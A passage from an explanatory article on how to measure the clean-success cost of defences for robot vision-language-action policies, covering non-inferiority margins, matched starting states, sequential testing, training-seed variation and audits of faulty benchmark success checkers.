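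Some published results show the difference this makes. I chose the margins below after seeing the results, so the verdicts are only illustrations. The calculation treats each policy's 500 episodes as independent.

| Policy, suite and defence | Clean success | Measured cost | Largest plausible cost | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal, combined update | 97.2% to 97.2% | 0.0 points | 1.7 points | Pass | Pass |
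| OpenVLA-OFT, Long, own fine-tuning | 93.2% to 92.6% | 0.6 points | 3.3 points | Pass | Fail |
| π0, Goal, combined update | 93.8% to 92.8% | 1.0 point | 3.6 points | Pass | Fail |
| π0, Long, combined update | 81.0% to 75.8% | 5.2 points | 9.5 points | Fail | Fail |

Papers describe results like the middle two as a negligible loss. These results rule out a loss of 5 points but not one of 3, which would increase OpenVLA-OFT's failures by nearly half.

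A cap on the loss for each task is far harder to test. If a defence must pass ten tests, one per task, each with 80% power, a harmless defence passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 510 episodes per task for each policy, or 5,100 across the ten tasks, assuming 95% success and a 5-point margin. With the usual 50 episodes per task, the smallest workable cap is roughly 16 points per task, which would still catch defence Y, which lost 28 points on one task. A sensible compromise is a tight margin on the average and a loose one on each task, with extra trials planned in advance for any task where success seems to have dropped.

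### Starting both policies from the same state

Evaluators can save trials by running both policies from the same starting arrangements. Some arrangements, such as a bowl at the edge of the robot's reach, are hard for any policy. If one policy happens to get more of them, it can seem worse than the other even when it isn't.

Only the starts where the outcomes differ then affect the measured cost. Suppose that out of $n$ starts the defence turns $b$ successes into failures and $g$ failures into successes. The clean cost is $(b-g)/n$, and its standard error is

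$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+g-\frac{(b-g)^2}{n}\,} .$$

For example, suppose the undefended policy completes 475 of 500 episodes and the defended one completes 470, failing 15 that the undefended policy completed and completing 10 that it failed. The drop in success is 1.0 point with a standard error of about 1.0, so the largest plausible drop is 2.6 points. Ignoring the matching between episodes raises the standard error to 1.4 and the largest plausible drop to 3.4 points. With a 3-point margin, the defence therefore passes only if the analysis uses the matching.

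Matching saves more trials when the two policies tend to fail from the same starting states. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran each policy on 8,000 matched pairs of episodes, with a sudden change, such as a moved target, in one episode of each pair. The MolmoAct2 model succeeded in both episodes of 5,091 pairs, only without the change in 1,336, and only with it in 264. These counts imply that matching cuts the variance of the difference by about half, so an evaluator would need about half as many episodes for the same precision. But the two episodes in a pair also shared every action up to the change. Two different policies that share only a starting state would probably agree less often, so the saving would be smaller.

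Two success rates aren't enough for this calculation, because they don't show which episodes each policy failed. Jiang and colleagues examined claims of a new best result on LIBERO and found that the published scores were enough to prove significance for only 19.8% of them. Many of the others could be significant or not, depending on how much the policies' failures overlapped. Researchers can remove this doubt by publishing the outcome of every episode, with its task and starting state. Jiang and colleagues give a version of the paired test that handles each task separately, and they warn that repeating an episode from the same starting state doesn't always give the same result.

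### Stopping early without cheating

Results from a physical robot arrive one at a time, so evaluators may be tempted to check them early. An evaluator might run 50 trials, find no clear answer, add 20 more and test again. Each test is another chance to get the desired result by luck, so the true error rate rises above the stated 5%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator first chooses the error rate and the maximum number of trials. For each stage, STEP then calculates which pairs of success counts would be unlikely enough to justify stopping if the policies were equally good. It divides the permitted error evenly among the stages, so with an error rate of 5% and at most 500 trials per policy, each stage may add 0.01 percentage points.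 At each stage, the evaluator either stops and declares one policy better or continues testing.

When two policies differ a lot, the sequential test STEP avoids most of the trials. In a towel-folding task on a physical robot, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. In a comparison over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two older sequential tests needed 554 and 578.

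Close comparisons still need many trials. One policy put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials in one setting and 59% in a more cluttered one, and no method could distinguish the two success rates. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would take about 500 trials in each setting.

STEP tests whether one policy is better than another, without a margin. It can therefore reject a bad defence early, but it can't show that a defence is harmless. A loss of 30 points, like the one on the coloured balls, would probably show up within a few dozen trials. To accept a defence early, evaluators would need a sequential test built around the margin. Otherwise, they could run the full number of trials that the formula gives.

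### One trained policy or a training method?

All these numbers describe two particular policies, and they are enough for a developer deciding whether to install one finished policy. A researcher who claims that a defence generally lowers ordinary success by one point needs to train several policies with it, because training involves random choices and each run produces a different policy, as happened with the simulated walkers. Evaluators call these runs seeds, after the number that starts the random choices.

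Running more episodes doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose clean success varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, slightly less than the 3.4 that Lechner and colleagues found for a certified steering network. If one undefended policy and one defended policy are each tested for 2,000 episodes, the interval on the difference in their success is ±1.4 points from the episodes alone, but ±8.4 points once variation between runs is included. Training five policies of each kind and testing each for 400 episodes takes the same number of episodes and narrows the interval to about ±4 points.

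Training a large VLA five times is expensive, but researchers who can afford only one run can still honestly report its results as applying to that policy.

### When the success count is wrong

Statistical analysis can't correct for miscounted successes. In simulation, a short program called a success checker decides whether each episode succeeded. Its developers usually test it on expert demonstrations, so it may misjudge a learned policy that stops halfway or finishes the task in another way.

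*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks (RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo). A language model read each instruction and its checker's code, suggested situations that the checker might misjudge, and built them in the simulator. A second model, which never saw the code, judged from pictures of the scene whether the task was done. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects made the checker accept an unfinished task, and 21 made it reject a finished one.

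One checker accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted but not shaken, although the instruction required shaking it. Another accepted a mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimetres above the stand. A third rejected a stapler that the robot had put on the right mat, because the stapler was turned by five degrees.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored episodes from existing policies, which changed the verdict in up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on every benchmark, but a non-inferiority test depends on the size of the difference between two policies as well as on which one scores higher.

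If a checker misjudged both policies equally often, the errors would mostly cancel. They don't always do so:

| Benchmark | Change in measured success after repair, across the policies in the results table |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | −3.9 to −2.7 points |
| RoboCasa365 | −3.8 to −1.5 points |
| RoboDojo | +0.9 to +9.1 points |

On RoboDojo, repairing the checker changed the gap between two policies by as much as 8.2 points, more than a 5-point margin. Differences on single tasks were larger. In a task where the robot must press a bell, the X-VLA policy's success rate was 95% under the original checker and 20% under the repaired one, because the gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy, LingBot-VA, kept all its successes.

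These were different models, and a defended policy should resemble its undefended version more closely. But a defence can cause a change in behaviour that a faulty checker fails to detect. If it made the robot hesitate and stop just above the bell, the robot would never ring it, yet the measured loss of ordinary success would be zero.

Song and colleagues cite an earlier manual audit that found 22 bugs across LIBERO, its variants and three other benchmarks, but they didn't audit LIBERO themselves. Evaluators who use matched starts can begin by watching the pairs of episodes in which the checker scored one policy as a success and the other as a failure, since those pairs determine the measured loss of success. In the test with 15 lost and 10 gained successes, that means 25 pairs of videos. They should also watch a random sample of the pairs scored as two successes, because one of the two robots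 may not have finished the task.
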